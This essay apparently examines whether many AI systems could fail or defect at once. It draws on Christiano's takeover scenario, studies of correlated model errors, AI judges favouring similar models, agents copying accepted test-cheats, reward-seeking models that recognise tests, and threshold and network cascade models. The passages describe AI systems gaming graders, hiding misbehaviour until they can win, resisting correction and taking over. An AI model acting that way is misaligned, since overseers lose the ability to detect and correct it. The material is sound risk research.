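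An audience member objected that society was already in this position, since a failure of the power grid would kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano thought that plausible, but said he was talking about AI systems made in a certain way, not every electronic device. If all the systems trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned against people at that moment, he thought "we'd probably be OK", though this wasn't totally obvious and would depend on how cleverly they failed. He said that if all the cars failed, that might be enough to kill everyone, and nobody finds this claim striking. He was struck instead by the idea that misaligned AI systems might want to take over.

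The car example makes the recovery premise easier to accept, but it also shows how little follows from that premise alone. People have long depended on things like cars, whose joint failure they might not survive, and they accept this because cars have no common reason to fail on the same day. The premise becomes alarming only when combined with the survival and correlation premises. In Christiano's optimistic future, the recovery premise is true and the other two are false.

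In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something, such as misalignment or a malfunction, sets it off. They argue that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, because it is hard to rule them out in advance. They think society will probably reach this state unless it strategically manages the pressure to deploy AI, and that it would then have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

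This is a real disagreement with Christiano about whether trustworthy AI is enough. I side with Stix and colleagues on services.

An AI system that has merely malfunctioned won't resist repair, but if the repair takes 40 days and the food lasts 12, people will run out of food even if the AI is well aligned. Christiano's position is stronger on the question of control, because a malfunction gives a system no reason to keep people from rebuilding.

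### How much people depend on AI now

Christiano's "probably OK" came about three months after the release of ChatGPT. By 2026, a small number of models underpinned applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of users in all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Of the notable models produced in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

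According to the report, widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, parts whose failure stops everything that relies on them. A fault in one model can reach every application built on it, in several sectors at once. Regulators and even developers struggle to know everything that depends on a given model. Fixing a model after deployment also disrupts the work of everyone who uses it.

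These figures show how few suppliers there are and how many people they reach, but not how long anyone could manage without them. Hundreds of millions of people could lose a chatbot for a week and only be annoyed, while losing a system that balances a power grid could do more harm even if it has only one customer. To test the recovery premise, one would want to know what share of essential services has a recently tested manual fallback.

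Financial regulators have come closest to asking this question. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the rules that require British financial firms to withstand disruption, notes that the Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. Britain already has a regime, prompted by worries about cloud companies, for suppliers whose failure would hurt many firms at once, and the paper expects it to extend to major AI providers. Ordinary contingency plans are less reliable in a joint failure. A bank's plan to switch to a second AI supplier is sound if no other bank is switching, but if forty banks have the same plan and the same second supplier, most of them may have no fallback when they need it.

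### Armies or infrastructure?

In response to the 2019 essay, Ngo asked whether AI systems would need control of the military or of basic infrastructure, and the answer differs for each kind of failure.

In a breakdown, people fail to recover if they run out of food, water or power before they can restore supplies, so armies hardly matter. In a joint defection, control of infrastructure alone might be enough if people can't last long enough to replace it, and so might control of the military alone, because soldiers or robots can stop people from rebuilding. A loss of command requires only that leaders have no separate means of enforcement. Christiano's exchange with Shulman suggests that he didn't think control of the military was necessary either.

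That is still too general to test. For a particular country, the first step would be to estimate how many days people could last without each essential service and how many days they would need to restore it without the failed AI systems. Someone would also have to check that the people restoring it had radios, vehicles and door keys that worked without those systems. A city could measure much of this by running its deliveries by hand for a weekend. If the drill went badly, that would be strong evidence for the recovery premise in that city, and if it went well, the city would have a fallback, at least until the people who took part left.

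Measuring how far the machines could obstruct the recovery is much harder, because an influence-seeking planner would have good reason to cooperate with a drill. The best approach may be to work out what a planner with its permissions could do if it tried, and to remove the permissions that would let it do the most damage.

Delay in recognising an emergency also reduces the time left to recover. If the city takes five days to agree that it has an emergency, it will have only 7 of its 12 days of food left. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the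 risk.

Stix and colleagues offer a way to classify such cases, ranking loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is as severe as possible and permanent.

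The CrowdStrike outage was not a loss of control over AI, but on these axes it would rank fairly high for the number of people affected and low for persistence. The recovery premise is that the same shock becomes more persistent, or harder to interrupt, as dependence grows. A bad update that would have disrupted the city for a week in its first year of automation might leave it unable to recover in its eighth.

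Christiano's ending fits the scale less well. It would be permanent, but people might survive it, and some might live comfortably. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. They also say that the definition of loss of control in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, unlike the one in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible.

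### Does a model produce a threshold?

The numbers for the city were chosen to produce a threshold. David Johnston built a more serious model for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and published it in 2026. It concerns one industry, AI development, where developers already rely partly on AI to catch and repair misbehaving AI systems. If the AI systems they rely on misbehave too, developers lose the tools they would have used to find out.

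In the model, dependence on AI is the fraction by which progress would fall if the AI were removed. That fraction is *A*/(*A* + *H*), where *H* is the human labour that goes into building AI, which the model holds fixed, and *A* is the AI labour in the same units. Johnston estimates that AI currently speeds up human developers by about 20%, after applying a large discount to developers' own reports that is admittedly a guess. So *A* is a fifth of *H*, and removing the AI would cut progress by about a sixth. If AI labour doubles every five months, it equals human labour after about a year, and removing it would then halve progress. About 1.4 years later, it is ten times human labour, and removing it would cut progress by about 91%.

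Dependence thus rises from a sixth to nine-tenths in under two and a half years, without a sudden jump. In the model, nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour, and there is no single moment of handover.

The outcome depends on the share of AI labour that is "uncooperative", meaning that it undermines oversight and tends to pass this trait on to the systems it helps build. The share starts at 5%. Cooperative systems produce some uncooperative work by accident, which Johnston calls leakage and puts at about 6%. Uncooperative systems produce more uncooperative systems, while monitoring catches some of them and developers fix some of those caught. On Johnston's central estimates, the share rises and settles at about 25%. He treats anything over 10% as high risk, a threshold he describes as somewhat arbitrary.

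In this model, no level of dependence is a point of no recovery. The model converges on the same long-run path whatever the initial share of uncooperative systems, but the outcome changes sharply with the leakage rate and the speed of fixes. Halving the leakage rate keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, and so does fixing known problems about six times as fast. If developers fix problems more slowly than the central estimate, uncooperative systems take over completely in the model.

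This is mildly encouraging for the recovery premise. If the model is right, a society that depends heavily on AI could still recover by improving its monitoring and repairs, though one that has barely begun to depend on it could already be heading for trouble.

But the model leaves out most of the mechanisms that would create a point of no recovery. It doesn't let a large uncooperative pool attack the cooperative one, or let the cooperative pool run out of capacity to suppress the uncooperative one. Johnston considers the model informative only while uncooperative systems are a small minority. Its failures are smooth because he holds the rates constant, and a sudden jump in leakage makes them abrupt.

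When he let the rates vary over time, the proportion of simulated futures that stayed under the 10% line fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how much the rates varied. His explanation, which applies well beyond AI development, is that a good spell adds little lasting safety, while a bad spell can be permanent if it carries the system past the point of no return. The food-delivery city is in the same position. However many years pass without a failure, one bad fortnight after the seventh year would be enough to leave it unable to recover.

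## Why many AI systems might fail at the same time

Even a society that depends heavily on its machines has little to fear if they fail one at a time. The correlation premise is that enough of them would fail together to cause a collapse, and some arithmetic shows how much the risk depends on this premise.

Suppose the city runs 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, so that on average one fails a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly 30 fail in the same year is C(100, 30) × 0.01³⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁵, where C(100, 30) is the number of ways to pick 30 systems out of 100. Including the chances of 31 or more failures barely changes this result.

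Now suppose that a tenth of each system's risk comes from one cause they all share, such as a bad update from a common supplier. Each system still has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, with 0.9% from independent causes and 0.1% from the shared one. The city still sees about one failure a year on average. But about once in a thousand years the shared cause occurs, and all 100 systems fail together.

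Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, the simplest of their common-cause models. Beta (*β*) is the share of a component's risk of failure that comes from a cause it has in common with the others, here 0.1. If each component fails with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability *βp*, however many there are, so a city with 1,000 systems would be no safer. Engineers who install spare pumps and generators worry about beta because a spare doesn't help if the same cause disables both it and the original.

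Beta is hard to estimate from experience when *p* is small. A city with the shared cause has a 99% chance of going a decade without a mass failure, and in that case its records would look almost the same as those of a city with independent systems.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every system. Suppose instead that three suppliers provide 50, 30 and 20 of the systems, and each supplier has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fault that disables all its systems. A year with 30 or more failures then happens about once in 500 years, twice as often as before, because either of the two larger suppliers can cause one. But all 100 systems fail together only about once in a billion years. Buying from several suppliers makes fairly large failures more common and total failure far rarer, provided that the suppliers' faults are independent. Much of the evidence about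 AI concerns whether they are.

### What AI systems have in common

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many applications run on a few models. Models with different names can also be closely related, because developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 paper on weaknesses that models share, warns that the smaller model can inherit the stronger one's exploitable defects without anyone noticing.

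*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three likely reasons for unrelated models to make similar errors: the big developers all train on much of the same public internet, all adjust their models with human ratings of helpfulness, and nearly all use the same basic design, the transformer. Systems may also share monitoring software, which can itself cause widespread failures, as in the CrowdStrike outage, which began in a security product.

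The theory behind these worries goes back to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that plants a single variety of a crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that even when each decision-maker is right to adopt the same scoring rule, society can end up worse off than with noisier, independent judgements, because the shared rule makes everyone fail together. Similarly, one patrol planner may be the best choice for every city, and no single city has much reason to choose a worse one for the sake of variety.

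### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

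Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a company with 2.2. On the larger one, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. If higher accuracy does make models' errors more alike, the three suppliers in the example above will become less independent as their products improve.

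Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of this is because the models rightly agree that certain applicants are unsuitable, but applicants whom they all wrongly rank low also get no interviews.

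The same pattern appears in code. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of that experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, whose failures also overlapped substantially. It describes another study, of twelve models on 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

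Copies of a single model are the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.68. By a standard formula, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred equally correlated agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

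How surprising these shared errors are depends on how often one expects independent models to make the same mistakes. Two strangers who both get the capital of Australia wrong will probably both say Sydney, even though nobody trained them together. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that measured monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independence or the set of models and questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Some of that correlation may come from upsets that nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

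Jo's criticism matters a great deal for explaining the correlation, but less for the city. If two planners both take silent phones to mean calm streets, the robberies happen whether the planners learned the mistake from the same data or the situation would fool any planner. The cause does affect the remedy, because buying from a second company can protect the city from one company's bad data but not from a situation that would fool any planner.

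The larger gap is that the leaderboards show models failing on the same questions, while a correlated automation failure requires them to fail in the same period. A patrol planner and a hospital staffing system handle different situations on an ordinary day, so a weakness they share may show up in March in one and in October in the other. For both to fail at once, something like the month-long blackout has to strain them at the same time. The studies of wrong answers therefore support the correlation premise only in part. They suggest that a shock is more likely to expose the same weakness in many places, but they give no estimate of how often such a shock will come.

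### When the checkers share the weakness

Correlated mistakes do more damage when one AI system checks another. A city that uses one AI system to plan and another to audit the plans relies on the auditor to catch the planner's mistakes, and the auditor is likely to miss the mistakes they share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine models as judges of 39 others. They scored the similarity of two models as (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. In a simplified version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. Two models with that accuracy that agree on 91% of questions would score 0.5. The full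 measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option.

The AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study covers multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish what causes the similarity. Still, the trend is a concern for plans to give AI more of the checking as it improves, because the checkers may make the same mistakes as the models they check.

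Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques. Developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", which means combining several imperfect protections in the hope that one will work where another fails. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. The beta-factor model covers cases of partial correlation. If a tenth of each protection's failure risk comes from a shared cause, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than a single protection that fails 1% of the time.

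Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to add to current models shared the most weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are all vulnerable if models learn early to fake good behaviour or if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Progress in AI could also defeat all three. Human raters can't judge work far beyond their own skills, however slowly AI reaches that level, and a sudden jump in ability could leave an AI rater or a weaker supervisor too far behind the model it is training. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if models apply their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

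Some combinations of techniques look less likely to fail together. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, but it is weak against debaters who collude. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, has roughly the opposite strengths. Dung and Mai reasoned through each case rather than measuring failures, and they call their analysis exploratory. A shared vulnerability means only that both techniques might fail under the same condition, so the overlap doesn't give a value for beta.

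The same problem arises in deciding whether a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical case in which ten AI-written studies each conclude that the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. The ten studies would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they may be worth little more than one if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave. The AIs that write the studies also share training data, and the humans who review them share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that results can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learns a trick that many past studies assumed was impossible, all those studies become unreliable at once.

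### Cheating that spreads

The systems discussed so far only made mistakes, but those in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) broke an explicit rule. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In the basic set-up, an agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The only way to pass was to write code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

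Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid found that the difference came from a single sentence telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of the 68 lone agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

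When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that kept cheating in each. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

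A company that tested these agents one at a time could have estimated *p* but not beta. It would have measured a 7% rate of cheating, but one sentence or one example could then have raised that rate across the whole team.

The effect also had limits. It was strongest within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, never changed, so there was no lasting change in the models. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Agents in a shared workspace can pick up misconduct from each other, but planners in different cities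 may never see each other's work, so how a failure might spread between them through the economy is a separate problem.

### From shared mistakes to shared motives

Planners that misread silent phones fail together only if the phones go silent everywhere. Planners that want power can fail together without sharing a mistake, because they will turn on the city in the same period if the same change, such as the city's growing dependence on them, makes it worthwhile for each. So models giving the same wrong answers is weak evidence that they have the same aims.

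The best-studied candidate for a shared aim is reward. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model try many actions and reinforce the ones that a grader, usually an automatic scoring program, scores highly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward-hacking when it gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking when it works out what will score highly and acts on that. The boat that circled for power-ups instead of finishing its race was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is still reward-seeking. That model is the harder case for the survival premise because its record shows no cheating.

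Good behaviour doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from an honest model. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. A model that follows its developers should do what it believes the leadership wants, and a reward-seeker should do what it believes the grader wants.

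Researchers used documents describing different graders to test saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

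This is one company's model, tested mainly on coding, and a developer would normally add safety training before release. Højmark and colleagues argue that the trait could be common, and they point to other signs of it. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check. Monitoring of the model's internal activity also found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the belief-changing experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and didn't find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the trait, at least in the amounts and forms tried so far.

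In theory, training could lead many AI systems to work out what their graders want, even if nobody rewards that trait itself. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to track how a trait spreads through a population. When offspring inherit the trait unchanged, the change in its average level each generation equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In training, reward plays the part of reproductive success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's attempts involve working out what the grader wants, and that these earn 1.2 points on average while the others earn 1. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their scores, the share rises to 11.8% after one round and to about 81% after twenty.

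*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy training run that rewarded only the quality of an action. A trait that wasn't part of the reward still spread when it happened to go along with quality, and declined when it went against it. This resembles Christiano's case of a policy that wants paperclips and gets good scores for the sake of paperclips. The run also confirmed that a trait can't spread if no attempt ever shows it.

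Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general mathematical account of such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A trick that works on one kind of task in fifty is reinforced only when that kind comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all fifty. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training likewise makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

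If this is right, the shared cause may be how developers train their models, so buying from a different company wouldn't remove it. The large developers all use reinforcement learning on many tasks, so each could independently produce models that seek reward. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too little variety in it, though nobody has shown that this explains the result.

A model that seeks reward does not necessarily seek influence. Højmark and colleagues note that some reward-seekers may want approval for its own sake, while others may want it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two. Either kind might stop cooperating once the graders lost their power over it, and a model that cares only about its score might try to take over the scoring. These predictions are untested because no model has been in that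 situation.

The finding most relevant to the survival premise is that the trait would be difficult to remove. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as an honest model, so training doesn't correct it. Testing is also unreliable because some models recognise the tests. In one example that the researchers selected, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The evidence supports half of the premise. An unwanted motive can grow in training and survive the usual tests, but the motive that researchers have found is a wish to score well, and they haven't shown that it becomes a drive for power.

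### Why the failures might coincide

Christiano covered both motives in his 2023 talk. In one, AI systems seek high reward by corrupting the measurements that produce it, and may even disempower the people who could correct the record. The other is the paperclip case again, in which a system with an arbitrary goal scores well to avoid being changed. To show why such behaviour is hard to remove, he described an AI that disables a server. If a person marks this down, the system may learn to leave servers alone, or it may learn to prevent anyone from marking it down. Christiano found it very unclear which of these training would teach. He gave his conclusions probabilities in the tens of percent and expected that, if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come first.

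The last part of the talk explains why many systems might then fail at once. One badly behaved AI is usually not a problem in a world full of them, because others would oppose it, report it or help people correct it. A system that tried to seize its cluster of computers would lose. So, like the empire-building planners, every system behaves well until it has a chance of winning. As people hand over more, all the systems get that chance at about the same time, and if the most capable ones share a flaw, they then all have a reason to act.

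The 1% yearly risk in the beta-factor example was a steady chance of breaking down, so a long enough record would eventually reveal the shared part of it. For the systems Christiano describes, the risk of defection is close to zero until conditions change and may then be high for many of them at once. A hundred years without a defection before that change would therefore be no evidence about the risk in the year after it.

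He added that each system would join a takeover only if it expected the others to, as in a human revolt, so people might stay in control even when the machines could win. A war that weakened human oversight could upset this. A shared motive doesn't settle whether the systems would deliberately act together. It also matters how far ahead their goals extend. Asked whether a takeover might begin in one country, Christiano said that systems that only wanted to control a computer for 30 seconds would cause useful, localised failures. Sudden, worldwide failure requires systems that care about the longer term and are willing to wait.

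### Would differences between systems break the correlation?

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought all this required too much coincidence. He was reviewing a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI and wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, estimated about 0.5%. Part of the difference was that he gave a 25% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be possible by 2070, which now looks far too low. With Carlsmith's 65% instead, his estimate was 1.3%.

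His main objection doesn't depend on dates. He argued that AI doom requires either many systems to deceive people in a correlated way over a long period, or one system to leap so far ahead that the others can't check it. Otherwise, he expected a misaligned AI to meet resistance from specialised cyber-defence AI, capable language models and other nations' armies, just as badly behaved companies and governments meet resistance from their rivals. American and Chinese military AI would have orders to fight each other, and both countries would have strong reasons to make sure their systems followed those orders. For people to lose control, all these different systems would have to go wrong in a similar way from the start, and none could expose the others.

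The experiments give this reply some support. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In one team experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. A few trustworthy systems can make a large difference if they warn others early, but later warnings work less well. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it didn't.

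One developer's models may not always play this role. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Models from different companies aren't necessarily different systems, either. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers may overstate the diversity of a group of models, so an auditor has to measure how the models themselves behave.

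Carlsmith replied that Aschenbrenner had overlooked an obvious shared cause, which is that nobody may know how to align such systems. In that case, everyone who builds them would build misaligned ones, in both the United States and China. Misalignment could also be widespread if the only known way to align a system made it much less capable, because the competitive systems would then tend to be misaligned. He thought this kind of correlation was very plausible. He also expected plenty of deception, but he did not assume that the systems would coordinate it from the beginning or collaborate at all.

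He compared people's situation to that of chimpanzees. No single person rules the world, and people compete with and restrain each other, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. A world of rival AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, could leave people with as little say, even if the rivals restrained each other.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition between AI systems would protect people. It also requires much less correlation than Christiano's ending, since the systems only have to be misaligned in the same era. But chimpanzees didn't lose their place in a single year, and the comparison doesn't imply that people would. A shared failure to solve alignment is enough for a gradual loss of control, but an abrupt one also requires either motives that lead the systems to act in the same short period or a shock that triggers them all at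 once.

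## How one local failure could spread

Machines that share no flaw or goal can still fail together if each failure causes problems for the next machine. The spread premise is that a local shock could reach a whole society this way. It is easiest to test on ordinary malfunctions, which can be studied without guessing at the systems' goals.

The city's blackout led from silent phones to robberies to cancelled food orders, with frightened people making each step worse, as in Christiano's sequence in *What failure looks like*. But such a chain is easy to make up, and most real shocks die out. A useful account has to explain why one shock stops after two failures while another spreads to everything, and whether a slow change could make a safe city vulnerable to the kind that spreads before anybody noticed.

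### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how a riot can spread from one person. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. Suppose a crowd has 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins in. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

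The same arithmetic applies to machines. Let a system's threshold be the number of other systems that must fail before conditions become too unfamiliar for it to handle. If the city's 100 systems have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first failure sets off all the others. If engineers retrain the system with threshold 1 to tolerate one more failure, only the system with threshold 0 fails.

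No real city has such evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the spread grows, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. In his equation, *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting in round *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The riot settles when the share rioting stays the same from one round to the next. A tiny change in the crowd's thresholds can remove the low settling point, and the next one is close to 100 rioters. Granovetter could explain this jump geometrically but found no obvious sociological reason for it.

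Gradual delegation would probably lower the average threshold, because the city lays off the people who used to cover for a failing system. The table shows Granovetter's equation applied to 100 systems, with invented average thresholds and a standard deviation of 10.

| Average threshold | Systems failing on an ordinary day | Failures beyond which the rest follow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 22 |
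| 25 | about 1 | about 14 |
| 22 | about 3 | about 8 |
| 21 | nearly all | none needed |

The city's officials see the middle column, which hardly changes until the last row. The right-hand column is the city's margin of safety, and by the third row it has shrunk by almost two-thirds. The step from 22 to 21 is the smallest in the table, but it makes everything fail. So a gradual change can end in a sudden collapse without an unusually large shock. Real thresholds may not follow a bell curve, though, and with a different distribution, the failure could be much more gradual.

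Granovetter wrote the model for people, so it easily fits Christiano's frightened population. A nurse has a threshold for staying home, and a driver for refusing to enter a district. People also react to what they hear, so a false rumour of a breakdown can have as much effect as a real breakdown.

Chance also affects how far a failure spreads. Suppose many cities each buy 100 systems at random from a market in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. By Granovetter's calculation, about 37% of the cities get no system with a threshold of 0, so no failure starts. Another 14% get one such system and none with a threshold of 1, so only one system fails. Two cities with the same suppliers and habits could therefore have very different histories, and a decade without failures in one would be poor evidence about the other.

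### Networks that absorb nearly everything

In Granovetter's crowd everyone can see everyone else, but a patrol planner takes data from only a few other systems. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies the thresholds to a network, where each system fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours, the systems it depends on, have failed. If that fraction is 18%, a system with five neighbours fails when one of them does (20%), but a system with six survives a single failure (just under 17%).

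A single failure can spread widely only if enough of the fragile systems are linked to each other. Once those have all failed, each sturdier system has several failed neighbours and fails too.

Adding connections gives a failure more paths to spread, but it also makes each failed neighbour a smaller share of a system's neighbours, and so less likely to bring that system down. At the 18% threshold, Watts found large cascades when systems had between roughly one and six neighbours on average. Near the upper end of that range, nearly every shock dies out at once, but the rare one that reaches the fragile cluster spreads through the many links to almost every system. In one set of 1,000 trials near that limit, a single cascade occurred and covered the entire network, though the shock that started it looked no different from the others.

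Watts calls such systems robust yet fragile. As with a rare shared fault, a long safe record would be poor evidence that the city was safe.

He also found that varied thresholds make a network less stable, because some of the systems are very easy to topple. If all 100 of the city's systems ran on one model and had the same threshold of 25, a shock that took out 24 would spread no further, but one that took out 25 would take out the rest. Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that one fault disables everything, but it may also bring in weak systems that can start a cascade. He found that varying the number of links each system has makes the network more stable against random shocks. However, a failure at one of the most connected points is much more likely than an average failure to set off a cascade. An AI provider that serves half the city would be such a point.

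### When two networks need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied pairs of networks like these. In their model, a node works only if it stays connected to the main body of its own network and its partner in the other network works too. Removing some nodes from the first network cuts off others, and the partners of all these nodes in the second network then fail. That breaks up the second network, which causes more failures in the first, and so on until the damage stops or nothing is left.

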